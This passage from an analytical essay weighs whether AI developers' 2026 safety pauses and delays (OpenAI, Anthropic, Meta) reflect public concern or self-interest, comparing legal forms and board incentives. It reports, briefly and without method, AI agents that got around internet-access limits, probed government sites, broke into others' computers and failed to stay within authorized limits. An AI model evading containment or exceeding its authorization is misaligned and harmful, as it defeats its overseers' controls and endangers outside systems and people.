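Both companies gave up time in a close race, though they could keep selling their existing models. Both described the pauses as safety measures. Management seems to have made the decisions, and neither company has published an account of its board's role in them.

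Almost every other motive also favored caution. The companies faced lawsuits and investigations, and an agent that can break out of a test might also damage its developer's systems or steal its models. The directors had a personal reason too. Boeing's stockholders sued over the board's decision to leave the 737 MAX in service after the first crash, which they said was a red flag. Directors of an AI company who let training continue unchanged after a comparable warning would risk the same claim.

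News reports differ on what led to OpenAI's second pause. On 20 September an agent in training got around the company's limits on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites.

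The meaning of the pause depends on which account is right. The chatbot incident apparently hurt nobody, so if it was the main cause, OpenAI accepted an open-ended delay because of what a small failure revealed about its controls. If the main cause was instead that its agents had probed government computers, OpenAI would have had far more reason to fear for itself.

OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. By mid-November it had assigned outside evaluators to its largest reinforcement-learning run, which suggests that training on that scale had restarted or soon would.

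### A shelved model and a late one

In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI withheld the model even though its main competitor, Anthropic, had released Claude Opus 5.5 only days before.

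This is better evidence that a developer will pay for safety than the August pauses were, because OpenAI acted on test results before the model had reached the public. But business customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another incident would have been very costly for OpenAI. The delay may also be short. Mowshowitz was already looking forward to a GPT-6.2 Astra when he reviewed Anthropic's prospectus.

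OpenAI does not appear to have said whether its managers or its Safety and Security Committee made the decision. If the directors considered the release as a safety question, OpenAI's charter barred them from taking the lost revenue into account.

Altman postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing in the same month. Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that he cited safety and called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". It also reports that unstable markets had led other companies to delay their listings. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives OpenAI another commercial reason to wait, since it can first see how investors receive Anthropic. Altman may have been sincere, but the delay probably also served OpenAI's commercial interests.

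Mark Zuckerberg disclosed on 15 September that Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta used the time for more safety testing and security reviews. Nobody has reported an incident involving Muse that would have forced the delay.

In the post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces in full, Zuckerberg called the delay "the right thing for people and for us". He wrote that people will not want agents that don't do what they ask, and that developers face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. His company had settled with the states over its social media products three weeks earlier.

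Under the firm-specific model, Meta's directors may protect the public when this also benefits Meta, and Zuckerberg claimed both benefits with the phrase "for people and for us". His account is also the main public evidence for the delay. He gave it while arguing that the industry did not need a coordinated slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as a company that slows down without being asked.

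### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, is the most detailed public statement by a leading developer about what caution might cost. In a passage that Yeni Şafak quotes, Anthropic warns that its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. In Mowshowitz's reading, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

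In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for the world to keep the option of slowing down. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic would pause only if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to an article from Fudan University, Anthropic thought a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less. Amodei repeated the call for a slower pace on 12 September, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later.

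Anthropic has a financial reason to prefer a joint slowdown. It warns that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An industry-wide pause might protect Anthropic from a rival's accident in a way that pausing alone would not.

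A long pause could be expensive for the company. Its products go out of date quickly, and Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Its cloud computing commitments, most of which it cannot cancel, average roughly $1 billion a week, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by Mowshowitz. But a pause of a few weeks would not endanger the company, because it could use some of that computing power to serve customers while training was paused, and it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

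In Hart and Zingales' model, a shareholder would vote for the $100 million delay in the epidemic example if she gave other people's losses a weight of only 0.2%. If a six-month delay cost $10 billion, which is plausible for a company of Anthropic's size, she would need to give those losses a weight of 20%. Many decent people might still vote for the delay, but it would no longer be an easy decision.

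Public investors will not be able to force Anthropic to hurry, because the share structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) leaves control with the founders and the trustees. Pressure to hurry would come instead from employees who hold stock, from suppliers and from the need to raise more money. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. We can't tell from the 2026 decisions whether it would, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both growing very fast when they made them.

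### Comparing the companies by legal form

| Decision | Legal form | Who decided | Incident at the company first? | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses Altman, 2023 | For-profit company under a nonprofit | Nonprofit's board | No | Strongly against |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | PBC | Board, presumably | No | In favour |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | PBC | Management, apparently | No | Mostly against |
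| Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview | PBC | Management, apparently | No | Lost sales, but less risk of a damaging misuse |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause training | PBCs | Management, apparently | Yes | Lost time, but less legal and security risk |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | PBC | Not public | Yes, with other models | Lost sales, but less risk of another incident |
| Meta delays Muse | Ordinary corporation | Management, apparently | None reported | Lost time, but a more reliable product |

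Most of the costly decisions came from public benefit corporations, but caution has not consistently followed from having a public-benefit charter. Anthropic dropped its pledge despite its charter, and Meta delayed a model without having one. Zuckerberg has also committed most of Meta's computing power to serving users instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement, which is central to Anthropic's plans. That promise costs Meta less than it would cost Anthropic, because Meta makes its money by serving users.

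With so few companies, even a perfect correlation between legal form and delaying a model would prove little. Two of the five leading developers are PBCs. If two of the five had delayed a model for reasons unrelated to legal form, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that they were the two PBCs.

Factors other than the charter could also explain these companies' caution. Founders who worry about catastrophe are more likely to choose a public-benefit charter, so a careful decision may reflect their views rather than the charter. The incidents that led to the pauses happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, and other developers may have had less reason to stop. Comparing OpenAI with its own past does not help much. Its rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions dates from October 2025, but its models became far better at hacking in the following year, which alone could explain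 why it became more cautious.

Publicity further distorts the sample, because companies have good reason to announce that they delayed a model for safety but usually don't disclose that they overruled their safety staff. The absence of Google DeepMind and xAI from the table is therefore little evidence of how careful either company is.

### Two ways to read the record

On the more favourable reading, directors and managers do accept costs to protect the public. Anthropic refused the Pentagon and limited access to Mythos Preview before any disaster could have prompted either decision. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee had requested delays, which also came before the Hugging Face attack.

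On the less favourable reading, companies pay for safety mainly once an incident threatens them. The training pauses came after the companies' agents had broken into other people's computers, and OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks. Anthropic removed a commitment that might one day have made it lose the lead. The title of the Tech Trenches article, which suggests that Anthropic kept the promises it could afford, summarises this view fairly.

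The second reading explains the August pauses well, but not the refusal to the Pentagon. The timing of the pauses is also weaker evidence for this reading than it first appears. An incident threatens a company, but directors also learn from it that their controls don't work, so a board that cared only about the public would have paused in August too.

How developers respond to a rival's incident is a better test, because the incident gives them much the same warning but poses less of a legal threat to them. The favourable reading would be much stronger if Google, Meta and xAI had paused similar training after the Hugging Face attack, but none of them seems to have announced a pause. This is only weak evidence against them, because they may have checked their systems and found no problem, or they may have been training their agents differently.

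The strongest evidence would come from a model that customers wanted but that endangered only other people. An agent that ignores its instructions does not qualify, because it also harms its owner. Mythos Preview comes closest, but if a buyer had used it for a major attack, Anthropic might have lost its reputation and perhaps a good deal of money in damages.

### Records that could settle the question

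Board minutes are unreliable evidence of directors' motives because lawyers usually draft or review them with future lawsuits in mind. The law would also bias them differently at different companies. Meta's directors are legally safest if they record a business reason for caution, even if they acted out of concern for the public. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider profit on safety questions, so their minutes will probably mention only the mission, even if the directors were thinking about revenue.

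Documents written before a decision would be more revealing. If they showed that safety staff had asked for a pause in May and managers agreed only after the July attack, that would support the less favourable reading. Drafts could show whether a pause became shorter after someone estimated its cost. Legal advice, if a company ever disclosed it, could show how much the directors feared being sued.

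Lawsuits sometimes make such papers public. Nearly two years after Altman's dismissal, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's suit that he had prepared a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. His testimony supports the view that the directors dismissed Altman over concerns about his honesty, not over a particular model. Stockholders can also ask to inspect a company's records, but since 2025 Delaware has mostly limited them to formal board materials. Stockholders tend to ask after a disaster, so the records of a decision to be careful may never become public.

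California's suit over the Hugging Face attack could reveal more, because the attorney general can demand internal documents about what OpenAI knew and when it decided to stop. From 2027 the state will also publish annual reports on the critical incidents that developers report under SB 53, but the reports will not identify the companies, so outsiders will not be able to match an incident to a pause.

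Regulators or embedded evaluators could also count how often safety staff ask for a delay, how often they get one, and how long it lasts. Two companies might announce the same number of pauses even if one granted every request and the other refused nine out of ten. Requests made before an incident would be the most useful to count, particularly those about dangers to people who were neither customers nor stockholders.
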